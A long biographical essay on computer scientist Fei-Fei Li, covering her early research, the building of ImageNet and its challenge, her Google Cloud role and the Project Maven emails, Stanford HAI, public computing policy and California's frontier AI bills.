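# Fei-Fei Li's career: from Princeton physics to ImageNet, Stanford HAI, World Labs and AMD

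## Education, university posts and ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li is a Chinese-born American computer scientist who works in computer vision, the branch of AI that gets machines to interpret images and video. She is best known for leading the creation of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images labeled by category, which her group began in 2007. In 2012 a team used ImageNet to show how well objects could be recognized by deep learning, a type of machine learning in which many-layered neural networks learn their own features from data. Nearly all of today's AI builds on deep learning. Li has spent most of her career at Stanford University, where she co-founded an institute for human-centered AI (HAI). She also co-founded the company World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD bought in November 2026.

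| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Assistant professor |
| 2007–2009 | Princeton University | Assistant professor |
| 2009 onward | Stanford University | Assistant professor; associate professor with tenure from 2012; full professor from 2018 |
| 2013–2018 | Stanford AI Lab | Director |
| 2017–2018 | Google Cloud | Vice president and chief scientist of AI and machine learning |
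| 2019 onward | Stanford HAI | Co-founder and co-director |
| 2020–2022 | Twitter | Board member |
| 2024–2026 | World Labs | Co-founder and chief executive |
| 2026 onward | AMD | Chief scientist |

The rows overlap because Li kept her Stanford professorship while she worked at Google on sabbatical and at World Labs on partial leave.

### From Chengdu to Caltech

Li was born in Beijing in 1976 and grew up in Chengdu, Sichuan. Her father moved to Parsippany, New Jersey, when she was 12, and she and her mother followed a few years later. PD Soros' *About Fei-Fei Li*, a profile from the fellowship program that later helped pay for her doctorate, gives her age at the move as 15, while other biographies put it at 16. She turned 16 in July 1992, so a move around the middle of that year would fit both. She spoke no English when she arrived, and finished at Parsippany High School in 1995. She worked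 weekends at her family's dry-cleaning shop, and after starting at Princeton she still went home most weekends to help run it.

Li received her bachelor's degree in physics from Princeton in 1999, but wrote her thesis on hearing, under the electrical engineer Bradley Dickinson. It proposed a computational model of Huggins pitch, an illusion in which both ears receive the same noise except for a shift in timing within one narrow band of frequencies. The listener hears a faint tone that neither ear picks up alone, so the brain must create it by comparing the two signals.

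She chose the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for graduate school because of Pietro Perona, who worked on computer vision, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They advised her jointly, and she received her doctorate in electrical engineering in 2005. Sources disagree on the date of her master's degree. Two Stanford profiles, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Fei-Fei Li* and Stanford GSB's *Fei-Fei Li*, give 2001, while Caltech's alumni page, *Fei-Fei Li*, gives 2002. Caltech's date probably deserves more weight because Caltech granted the degree.

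One experiment from those years shows the purpose of the joint supervision. Most psychologists thought that people attending to one thing could detect only simple properties of anything else in view, such as the tilt of a line or a change in brightness. Li, VanRullen and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* by giving people two visual tasks at once.

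In the first task, five letters appeared at the center of the screen, each a T or an L turned at a random angle, and the viewer had to judge whether all five were the same. A mask of F's covered them after 133 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the viewer. Meanwhile, a color photograph appeared for 27 milliseconds at an unpredictable place away from the center, and a mask soon covered that too. The viewer held down a mouse button and released it as fast as possible if the photograph contained an animal. Half the photographs did, so guessing would score 50 percent.

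Viewers scored about 77 percent on the letter task alone and about 76 percent on the animal task alone. When they did both together, neither score fell significantly for any of the five viewers. The researchers then replaced the photograph with a target that looks much easier, either a single letter (T or L) or a disk with one red half and one green half, which viewers had to tell from its mirror image. Viewers scored 74 percent on the single letter and 78 percent on the disk when they did each task alone. When they also had to attend to the central letters, they dropped to 51 percent on both, which is no better than chance.

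Viewers probably did not glance at the photograph first and then go back to the letters, because that would have left them less time for the letters. When the team shortened the central display by only 66 milliseconds, scores there fell from 77 to 66 percent. The result held as well for vehicles as for animals, so it does not depend on an evolved alertness to animals. Viewers did respond more slowly in the double task (608 milliseconds against 491), which the team attributed mostly to the difficulty of preparing two responses. The sample was only five viewers, two of whom had co-written the paper, and each had trained for more than ten hours.

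Li and colleagues concluded that the brain can recognize a high-level fact about a scene, such as that it contains an animal, with little or no focused attention. Michael Cohen and colleagues disputed this in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention* (2011). They found that scene perception suffers if the main task is demanding enough, and argued that earlier experiments had left viewers some attention to spare. The question is still open. In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* (2026), Kumar and Srinivasan had people sort scenes into indoor and outdoor while looking for a letter. Accuracy was 79.4 percent when the letter was easy to find and 76.9 percent when it was hard, a small but real drop. "Little attention" therefore seems a safer conclusion than "none". Cohen's objection also doesn't refute the oddest part of the 2002 result, which is that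 whatever attention the viewers had left over was enough for a cluttered photograph but not for one letter.

Li also worked on software at Caltech. In *A Bayesian approach to unsupervised one-shot learning of object categories* (2003) and *One-shot learning of object categories* (2006), Li, Rob Fergus and Perona showed that a program could learn a new category of object from one to five pictures, while other methods needed hundreds or thousands. The program represented what it had learned about unrelated categories as a probability distribution over its model's parameters, then updated that distribution with the new pictures.

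### University posts and students

Li's first faculty job was in electrical and computer engineering at Illinois, from 2005 to 2006. She moved to Princeton's computer science department in January 2007 and to Stanford in 2009, where she received tenure in 2012 and became a full professor in 2018. She directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018 and was on leave at Google Cloud for the last part of that time.

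Her doctoral students include Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI; Timnit Gebru, who became a leading critic of bias in AI systems; and Olga Russakovsky, now a professor at Princeton. She and Russakovsky started a Stanford summer camp in 2015 that introduced ninth-grade girls to AI research. In 2017 it grew into AI4ALL, a nonprofit that Li chairs and that aims to bring a wider range of people into the field. By 2018 it had added programs at five more universities, including Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

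### Building ImageNet

Li began to think about a very large image collection in 2006, at Illinois. Many object-recognition programs then relied on templates, which were sets of features that a researcher had worked out by hand to identify a dog or a chair. Li and Krishna (2022) explain in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that a template covering poodles and German shepherds from every angle has to draw on too many pictures for anyone to design it by hand. The most popular data set of the day covered only twenty kinds of object. Li thought that even the best algorithm would generalize badly if its training examples did not reflect the real world, and that the field should therefore improve the examples first.

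This was compatible with the work she had just published on learning from five pictures, because that method relied on categories the program had already learned. Li and Krishna make a similar point about children, who by one estimate have seen about three thousand distinct objects by age six and can use them to tell apart tens of thousands more.

Few colleagues agreed. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea much too far, and her applications for federal grants failed. Part of the resistance was about status. Russakovsky told Schwarz (2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*) that "prestige comes from building models." But Li found an ally in Kai Li (no relation), a senior Princeton specialist in computer systems. His student Jia Deng became the lead author of the first ImageNet paper.

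Li began by taking ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a database of English that the Princeton psychologist George Miller had started in the 1980s. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had worked on WordNet for twenty years, had the office next to Li's. WordNet groups words by meaning into "synsets", or sets of synonyms, and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) counted about 80,000 noun synsets and aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them. Organizing pictures by meaning rather than by word also avoided an ambiguity in other collections, where the label "bank" could refer to a river bank or a financial institution.

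The team next collected candidate pictures from the web by sending each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team varied the queries. For "whippet" they also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, which they needed because only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

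About nine in ten of the candidate images did not fit their category and had to be removed. Li first hired undergraduates at $10 an hour, but worked out that at their pace the job would take 90 years. The team then tried having algorithms pick the pictures, but a collection made that way would contain only what existing algorithms could already recognize. In a hallway conversation, a graduate student told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. The team used it to recruit about 50,000 workers in 167 countries.

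Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures next to the definition of the synset and marked those that contained the object. Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more over fine distinctions, so the team had several of them vote on every picture and varied the number of votes by category. For each synset, at least ten people first voted on a sample of pictures. The team used those votes to calculate the probability that a picture showed the object, given its votes for and against. Two votes in favor and none against meant a 97 percent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the confidence for its category passed a fixed threshold.

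An independent group checked samples from every level of the ImageNet hierarchy and found that 99.7 percent of the pictures were filed correctly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the same rate from a later check by hand, which found 5 errors in 1,500 images. These figures measure whether a picture filed under "strawberry" contains a strawberry. They do not cover other things in the picture, which caused problems once people wanted to use the images to score programs.

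At the time of the 2009 paper, ImageNet held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, grouped into twelve branches such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. The team expected to reach about 50 million images within two years but never did. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, about 650 per category. It was still far larger and more varied than any other carefully checked collection for classifying images. The 2009 paper had a cool reception at first, and the main computer vision conference gave it a poster but no talk.

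### The ImageNet challenge

To get colleagues to use the collection, Li's team turned part of it into a contest, the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labeled images in 1,000 categories, then tested them on at least 100,000 new images whose labels the organizers withheld. The best-known earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

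Scoring had to deal with the strawberry problem. Each image carried one label, but it might show a strawberry and an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would be right about the picture and wrong by the label. So the organizers allowed five guesses. If image $i$ has the label $C_i$ and the program returns the guesses $c_{i1}$ to $c_{i5}$, let $d_{ij}$ be 0 where $c_{ij} = C_i$ and 1 otherwise. Over $N$ test images,

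$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j d_{ij}$$

Under the "top-5 error" measure, an image counts as an error only if all five of an entry's guesses are wrong. The organizers also tried scoring only the first guess, and a measure that penalized confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organizers kept only the top-5 error.

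Russakovsky and colleagues report the results for the first five years. The figures here are top-5 errors for entries that used only the provided training images.

| Year | Winner | Runner-up | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | Deep neural network |
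| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Deep neural network |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional neural network, a kind that applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and it had 60 million adjustable parameters. It took in raw pixel colors and worked out for itself which features mattered. The team trained it on graphics chips and used a new trick called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any few of them. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, still used hand-designed features. A second version of AlexNet, trained on extra ImageNet pictures, got the error down to 15.3 percent. (Li and Krishna write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 percent higher than the runner-up's.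 That number is really the relative cut in *error* by the second version. Accuracy itself rose from about 74 to 85 percent.)

The field quickly switched to deep convolutional networks. In 2013 the challenge drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined, and most of them entered such networks. By the last contest, in 2017, the best accuracy was about 97 percent, compared with roughly 95 percent for people. I would not make much of this "superhuman" result, because 120 of the 1,000 categories were dog breeds, and most people don't know that many.

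AlexNet's 2012 result partly vindicated Li's bet on data. I think ImageNet was necessary for it but far from sufficient. Neural networks had been around for decades but had worked only in narrow settings, such as reading handwritten numbers on checks, and Russakovsky thinks they lacked data. But everyone in the 2012 contest had the same data, and two years of ImageNet challenges had passed without much excitement, so the algorithm and the graphics chips clearly mattered too. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data and method on a harder task, in which programs had to find and locate every object in a picture. Between 2013 and 2014, additional training data raised scores by about 1 to 4 points, while one team's better method raised them by nearly 6 on the same data. Those gains came on top of an already large collection, though, so we can't infer from them how AlexNet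 would have done with twenty categories.

ImageNet was also useful beyond its own contest. Researchers found that a network trained on it learned features that carried over to other tasks, so they could start from that network and adjust it with much less new data. By 2022, according to Li and Krishna, almost every method in computer vision started this way. They name medical imaging as an exception, because ImageNet has no pictures of tumors and online workers without medical training cannot label them.

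### The labels for people

The same method caused problems when applied to pictures of people. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, whose nouns for people include slurs. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published an essay, *Excavating AI*, that criticized ImageNet for labeling photographs of people with words such as "kleptomaniac" and "loser". A photograph can't show that someone is a kleptomaniac, so the workers' votes could only record what they thought one looks like, and a program trained on those labels would learn the prejudice as fact. Crawford and Paglen also put up a website that applied such labels to visitors' portraits, and the insults it produced spread widely online.

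The ImageNet team had been working on the problem and announced its own remedy the same month. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including Li, Deng and Russakovsky, described it in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). Graduate students first went through all 2,832 categories of people and marked those that were offensive in any context, such as slurs, or sensitive depending on context, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The team removed the 1,593 marked categories, more than half the total, along with about 600,000 images. Online workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories could be pictured. Only 158 scored high enough for the team to consider them fit for visual recognition.

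Deng and colleagues had already noticed in 2009 that for some synsets, workers never reached a majority on any picture, and took this as a sign that the concept cannot be illustrated. But voting could not catch such a concept when most voters agreed on a stereotype of it. The damage to the challenge itself was limited, since its 1,000 categories included only three kinds of people: a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver.

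## Google Cloud, Project Maven and the Twitter board

### Google Cloud and AutoML

Li was still running Stanford's AI Lab in November 2016, when Google announced that it had hired her and Jia Li, a researcher from Snapchat. The two were to lead a new machine learning unit at Google Cloud, the division under Diane Greene that rents computing power and software to other organizations. Vanian (2016) reported in *Google Adds Artificial Intelligence Hotshots To Lead New Data Crunching Team* that Google saw AI as the key to growing that business. Fei-Fei Li started in January 2017 as a Google vice president and Google Cloud's chief scientist of AI and machine learning.

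The unit's slogan was "democratizing AI", which in practice meant selling AI to businesses that could not build it themselves. Google Cloud already offered ready-made models for common tasks such as translation, and tools for developers who knew machine learning. Neither suited a clothing retailer that wanted to sort dresses by neckline, because the ready-made models were too general and few retailers employed anyone who could train a new one.

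Cloud AutoML, launched on January 17, 2018 (Vanian, 2018), was meant for that retailer. The first version handled only images. A customer uploaded example pictures through a drag-and-drop page, and the service trained a model on them and ran it on Google's computers. It automated two jobs that normally need a specialist. One was adapting an already trained network to new pictures, as researchers did with networks trained on ImageNet (transfer learning). The other was choosing the network's design through neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps those that score best. Li co-wrote one of the papers behind this technique.

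In *Cloud AutoML*, Google's announcement of the service, Li and Jia Li promised a simple trial model in minutes and a finished one in as little as a day. Urban Outfitters was evaluating the service for labeling patterns and necklines, and Disney was using it to tag merchandise by character and color. The Zoological Society of London hoped it could identify the animals in millions of pictures from automatic cameras, which people had been sorting by hand. Li and Jia Li also reported that the service made fewer errors on ImageNet than "generic" image services, but they gave no figures and no comparison with an expert-built model, so it is hard to know how much quality customers gave up for convenience. Greene (2018), in *Google Cloud AI*, reported ten thousand new users of AutoML products in the two months after a wider release that July, but did not say how many kept using them.

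Li also started a research center in China, which she announced at a Google event in Shanghai in December 2017. In *Opening the Google AI China Center* (Li, 2017), she wrote that she and Jia Li would lead its research, with a team based in Beijing. The center was to do basic research and sponsor conferences. She argued that China had the talent, since largely Chinese teams had won the previous three ImageNet challenges, and that the science of AI "has no borders". Google disbanded the center two years later and has since added a note to Li's post saying that the company does no AI research in China.

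### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI interpret the footage from its roughly 1,100 drones. Google won part of the work that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

Accounts of the project's purpose differ. Google told employees that its part was for non-offensive purposes, but according to The Intercept (2018), the companies bidding for the work were asked to help analysts read the footage so that the military could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) includes part of an internal timeline, which gave the initial task as detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking certain kinds of objects. The two accounts can be reconciled, because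 such software does not fire weapons but can help analysts find targets. The timeline also mentioned that the team was considering "more challenging use-cases", so the scope might have grown.

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and more than 700 academics signed another. About a dozen employees resigned, according to The Intercept and Business Insider, though Kelleher (2018) reports "dozens" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. One departing engineer wanted a conference room named for Clara Immerwahr, a German chemist who opposed using science in war and took her own life in 1915.

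Management defended the work at first. Greene told staff that it was "not for lethal purposes" and worth only $9 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin argued that the world would be better off if militaries dealt with Google as well as traditional defense contractors. Fortune (2018) wrote that this reasoning could justify almost any risky decision.

At the end of May, *The New York Times* and then The Intercept published parts of an internal email thread from September 2017, just after Google had won the contract. Li was on the thread with Scott Frohman and Aileen Black of the defense sales team and some communications staff. Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, well above Greene's figure, and said spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, but Black's wording could also refer to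 the Pentagon's budget for the whole program.

The thread was largely about publicity. Black expected the news to leak and wanted Google to release it on its own terms. Li told Frohman to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" in any announcement. She called weaponized AI perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and the contract "red meat to the media." She worried about what would happen if the media reported that Google was "secretly building AI weapons" or technology to enable them. Google Cloud had spent 2017 promoting democratized AI, and she and Greene had been talking about "Humanistic AI for enterprise." She wrote that she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images."

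Li also backed the deal in the emails, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. But the passages that Gioino, The Intercept and Business Insider quote are all about how to present the contract, so they don't show how strongly she supported it or why.

When the *Times* asked Li about the emails, she replied that she believed in human-centered AI that benefits people. She said that working on "any project that I think is to weaponize AI" was "deeply against my principles".

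On June 1, 2018 Greene told the Google Cloud staff that Google would finish its work on Maven by March 2019 and not renew the contract. Greene did not rule out other military AI contracts. (In early 2019 a senior Google executive, Kent Walker, repeated the promise not to renew, in an email that The Intercept (2019) read as hedging on whether Google would cut its ties with Maven completely.)

Pichai had promised staff a set of rules, and Google published its AI principles on June 7. The company ruled out weapons, any technology whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

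These rules might not have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to label video. The surveillance clause was even weaker because countries dispute the norms on drone surveillance and espionage, as Peter Asaro, who co-wrote an open letter against the contract, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*. Asaro thought Google should have turned Maven down because of its possible link to targeted killing.

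### Two readings of the emails

Business Insider's *As expected, Google Cloud's head of AI will step aside* (2018) reported that Li's critics thought the emails showed she cared more about Google's image than about the ethics of military work. On this reading, the emails contradict the principle she later gave the *Times*, because she knew the customer was the Pentagon and the footage came from drones, saw at once that people might call the product a weapon, and responded by hiding the AI.

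The more charitable reading is that Li did not think Maven was a weapons project. Her principle covers projects that *she thinks* are meant to weaponize AI, and Google described this one as non-offensive. She worried about a theme the media might pick up, which is how someone would write about an accusation she thought was false. She could have sincerely refused to build weapons, believed that labeling drone footage wasn't building them, and still worried about the headlines.

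The charitable reading clears Li of a flat contradiction, but not of much else. It depends on a narrow definition of weaponizing AI, which is hard to defend given the bidding request that The Intercept described. Even on this reading, the advice about publicity looks bad. AI was the whole point of Project Maven, so an announcement that avoided "any mention or implication" of it would have misled the public about what Google was selling. If Li believed the work was harmless, she could have proposed explaining why.

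Still, the emails are weak evidence of what Li thought about the ethics of the project. The thread began after Google had won the contract, and its participants were discussing a press plan, so it is unsurprising that they focused on publicity. Reporters also chose which lines to print. The published record doesn't show whether Li raised objections elsewhere, was told in detail what the software would and wouldn't do, or never asked.

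It is unclear whether the Project Maven episode had anything to do with Li leaving Google. Greene announced on September 10, 2018 that Li would return to Stanford "as originally planned" and stay on as an adviser, and that Andrew Moore, a dean at Carnegie Mellon, would take over. CRN's *Google Cloud AI Head Fei-Fei Li Shifting To Advisory Role* reports that a Google spokesperson said the return had been the plan from the beginning. In the first chapter of her 2023 memoir, online as Macmillan's *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, Li describes a twenty-one-month sabbatical, which fits the dates of January 2017 to September 2018 in her Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute profile.

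A planned return is the most likely explanation, since professors on leave normally go back. But these statements all come from Google or Li, and all were made after the leak. Even if they are true, the controversy could have changed the date of her return or made her less inclined to ask for more time.

### What Li said about AI in war in 2026

In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to build weapons, Google removed the promise from its published principles. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company agreed in spring 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later rose to about a thousand. This time management did not give way, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the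 military. Under the agreement, the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the agreement does not bind the Pentagon to this condition.

Li returned to the subject that November, shortly after becoming AMD's chief scientist, in an interview for Walter Isaacson's podcast. Isaacson brought up drones and autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Iran, and asked her whether the danger was military use of the technology or technology companies refusing to serve national security. Li declined to choose, calling it a "very, very nuanced topic" without "a singular answer".

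She was firmer about what would happen, saying it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that the tools her field builds will stay out of military use. People have fought with whatever they had, from stones and fire to gunpowder and airplanes, she said, and "I believe it will be using AI." She called AI a double-edged sword. "Sometimes we need that to defend peace", she said, and sometimes people need to control it to prevent unnecessary harm. She hoped people would mostly use it to build a vibrant economy.

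Most of these comments aren't a shift from 2018, although Gioino calls them one. In 2026 Li predicted what armies will do, which she could do without changing what she said in 2018 about the work she would refuse.

The remark about defending peace is harder to explain as a prediction. If people sometimes need AI for defense, then some military uses are justified, and presumably someone ought to build them. In her 2018 statement, Li neither said nor denied this, and her support for Maven suggests that she already accepted some military work. So the change is mainly one of emphasis. In 2017 she wanted to keep the word "AI" away from a defense contract, and now she says openly that defense can be a good reason to use AI. She has not withdrawn the principle. Isaacson asked about the industry, and Li did not say whether she would now work on a weapon herself, or where she would draw the line between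 a weapon and a tool that helps someone aim one.

### The Twitter board

Li joined Twitter's board in May 2020, when she was back at Stanford and co-directing HAI. After buying the company, Elon Musk removed all nine directors, including Li, on October 27, 2022 and became the sole director.

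## Stanford HAI, policy advice and honors

### Founding HAI

Li was already thinking about an institute when she left for Google. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), she and John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost, trace it to a conversation in her driveway in the summer of 2016. Li told him that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, that very few were women, and that Stanford should bring the humanities and social sciences into the work. She later recruited two computer scientists, James Landay and Christopher Manning, and asked Etchemendy to direct the institute with her after he stepped down as provost in 2017. Stanford formally launched HAI on March 18, 2019. (Some biographies give 2009, which is the year Li joined Stanford.)

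HAI adopted three principles. Researchers should forecast AI's effects on people and let those forecasts guide its development. Applications should augment people rather than replace them. AI should become as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence.

Li had given examples of all three in *House Science Committee Testimony*, her written statement to Congress in June 2018. Facial recognition software worked best on white men, so its developers needed to study which people it worked poorly for. Stanford researchers were testing sensors that tracked hand-washing in a children's hospital, which could prevent infections without taking over nurses' work. A program in her lab had failed to identify a man and horse in a photograph as statues, captioning it "a man riding a horse."

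The principle about augmenting people is the most demanding, because it counts against any product sold as a way to replace workers. It is also hard to apply, since a tool that lets one nurse do the work of two augments her but may replace her colleague. HAI can't enforce its principles outside Stanford, so its influence depends on what it funds and whom it teaches. Seven years after the launch, Landay was still working to define what "human-centered AI" means in practice, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026).

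By then HAI had given out $60 million in grants and had a network of more than 400 scholars. In November 2026 it awarded another $3.5 million to seven teams in medicine, science, law and education. It has run an AI boot camp for congressional staff since 2019. HAI also publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI research, investment, performance and public opinion. The Index is older than HAI, which began as its partner and later took it over. An update in November 2026 put AI investment above $1 trillion and found that public sentiment and effects on jobs were more uneven than earlier work had suggested.

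HAI has been close to industry from the start. Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* lists 17 members of its first advisory council, 15 of them from companies or investment firms, including Google and Microsoft. This fits awkwardly with Li's view that private interests shouldn't control AI, though it isn't evidence that any company shaped HAI's findings.

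### Li's present position at Stanford

Sources call Li HAI's co-director, its founding director, or a professor on leave, and these descriptions were mostly true at different times. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Leadership* listed her as co-director and on leave from her professorship, with Landay as an acting co-director. Her leave was partial and ran from January 2024 to the end of 2025. HAI still called her co-director in February 2026.

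In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its data science program, kept the HAI name, and put Landay in charge. Li is now founding director and a senior fellow. She also co-chairs the advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, and advises the current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's profile of Li still listed her as a professor of computer science and mentioned neither a leave nor AMD, so it is unclear how she will divide her time.

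Li has continued to write about policy with HAI colleagues. In July 2026 they published a brief on how to govern world models, AI models that represent an environment and can generate or predict how it looks and changes. Li was then chief executive of World Labs, which makes such models, so she had a financial interest in the rules as well as expertise in the subject.

### Public computing for researchers

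Li's longest-running policy cause is giving university researchers the computers and data that companies have. She argued for this before the House Science Committee on June 26, 2018, while still at Google. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), however, lists her as the chair of AI4ALL. She wrote that AI was "simply too important to be owned by private interests alone" and that publicly funded research could give it a "transparent, ethical foundation".

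In March 2020 Li and Etchemendy called for a national research cloud, a shared pool of computing power and government data for academics. That year Congress created a task force, which included Li, to plan one under the name National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

The version that exists so far is much smaller. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot in which government agencies and more than 25 outside partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, supply researchers with computing time, data and models. The pilot has supported over 800 projects, according to NSF's announcement of a NAIRR operations center. GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

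The new center will run a single national portal, train users and coordinate the partners. NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026). That money is mainly for coordination and support, so it isn't directly comparable with the $2.6 billion, which was meant to pay for computers too. NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, though MeriTalk reported in September 2026 that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it.

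Li restated her case in a June 2026 interview with Rachel Nuwer of *Scientific American*. She said that federal science funding "hasn't increased for many, many years" and that computing power, data and talent were all "rapidly being concentrated" in private companies. She welcomed the technology those companies produce but called the trend "not sustainable in the long term" because basic research trains the next generation of scientists and produces the knowledge that later products depend on.

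ImageNet is good evidence for part of this. A university group built it and gave it away, and companies later profited from the methods it helped to prove. But Li built it after her federal grant applications had failed, and training a leading model now costs far more than training AlexNet did. NAIRR at its present size can help academics study and adapt large models, but not train rivals to the best ones. It also depends partly on donations from the companies whose dominance worries Li.

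### California's frontier AI bills

In 2024 Li joined a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. In the version that passed, developers had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could sue developers who did not comply.

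Li opposed the bill in an article for *Fortune* on August 6, 2024. She argued that:

- It would hold developers responsible for misuse that they couldn't predict.
- The shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.
- Universities would suffer most, because they rely on open models and can't afford to train their own.
- The thresholds for cost and computing power were arbitrary, and the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

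She also wrote that she favored regulating AI, but not in this way.

Li's point about shutdowns was weaker than it looked, because Wiener had already amended the bill to limit that duty to models under the developer's control. Nobody would have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. Her worry about liability holds up better, since a company can't supervise what strangers do with a model it has given away, and the safest response to the risk of lawsuits is to stop giving models away. It is hard to say how much this would have mattered, since the bill applied only to catastrophic harms and very expensive models. The bill would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster close to what Li had wanted for years.

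The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main objection, which resembled one of Li's, was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, even though a small model used for a sensitive purpose could be just as dangerous. The same day, he announced that Li would help the state develop an alternative, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley.

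Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It didn't endorse a particular bill, but Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| The report's recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish more about safety, security, testing and the sources of training data | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. The law doesn't require them to disclose data sources |
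| Encourage outside testing, and protect good-faith researchers from legal threats | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The law requires no audit and gives researchers no such protection |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger |
| Set up a system for reporting incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
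| Don't define the models covered by computing power alone, and keep the definition up to date | Keeps the $10^{26}$ threshold, but reserves the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A state department reviews the definitions every year |

California Compute's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li* calls her a co-author of the framework underlying SB 53. That description is fair for the rules on whistleblowers and incidents, but less so for outside testing, where lawmakers adopted little of the report's advice.

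Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework. Unlike SB 1047, the law has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers liable for catastrophes as such. It also revived the plan for CalCompute.

The report took extreme risks more seriously than Li usually does in her own name. It called the evidence for them uncertain, but argued that policy should consider harms not yet observed, and that inaction would have severe consequences if the worst fears prove right. Li signed the report as one of several authors, so the wording may not be hers.

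### Views on AI risk and jobs

Before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, Li argued that AI policy should rest on "science, not science fiction", meaning that governments should address what AI can do now rather than visions of utopia or apocalypse. She added that today's chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness.

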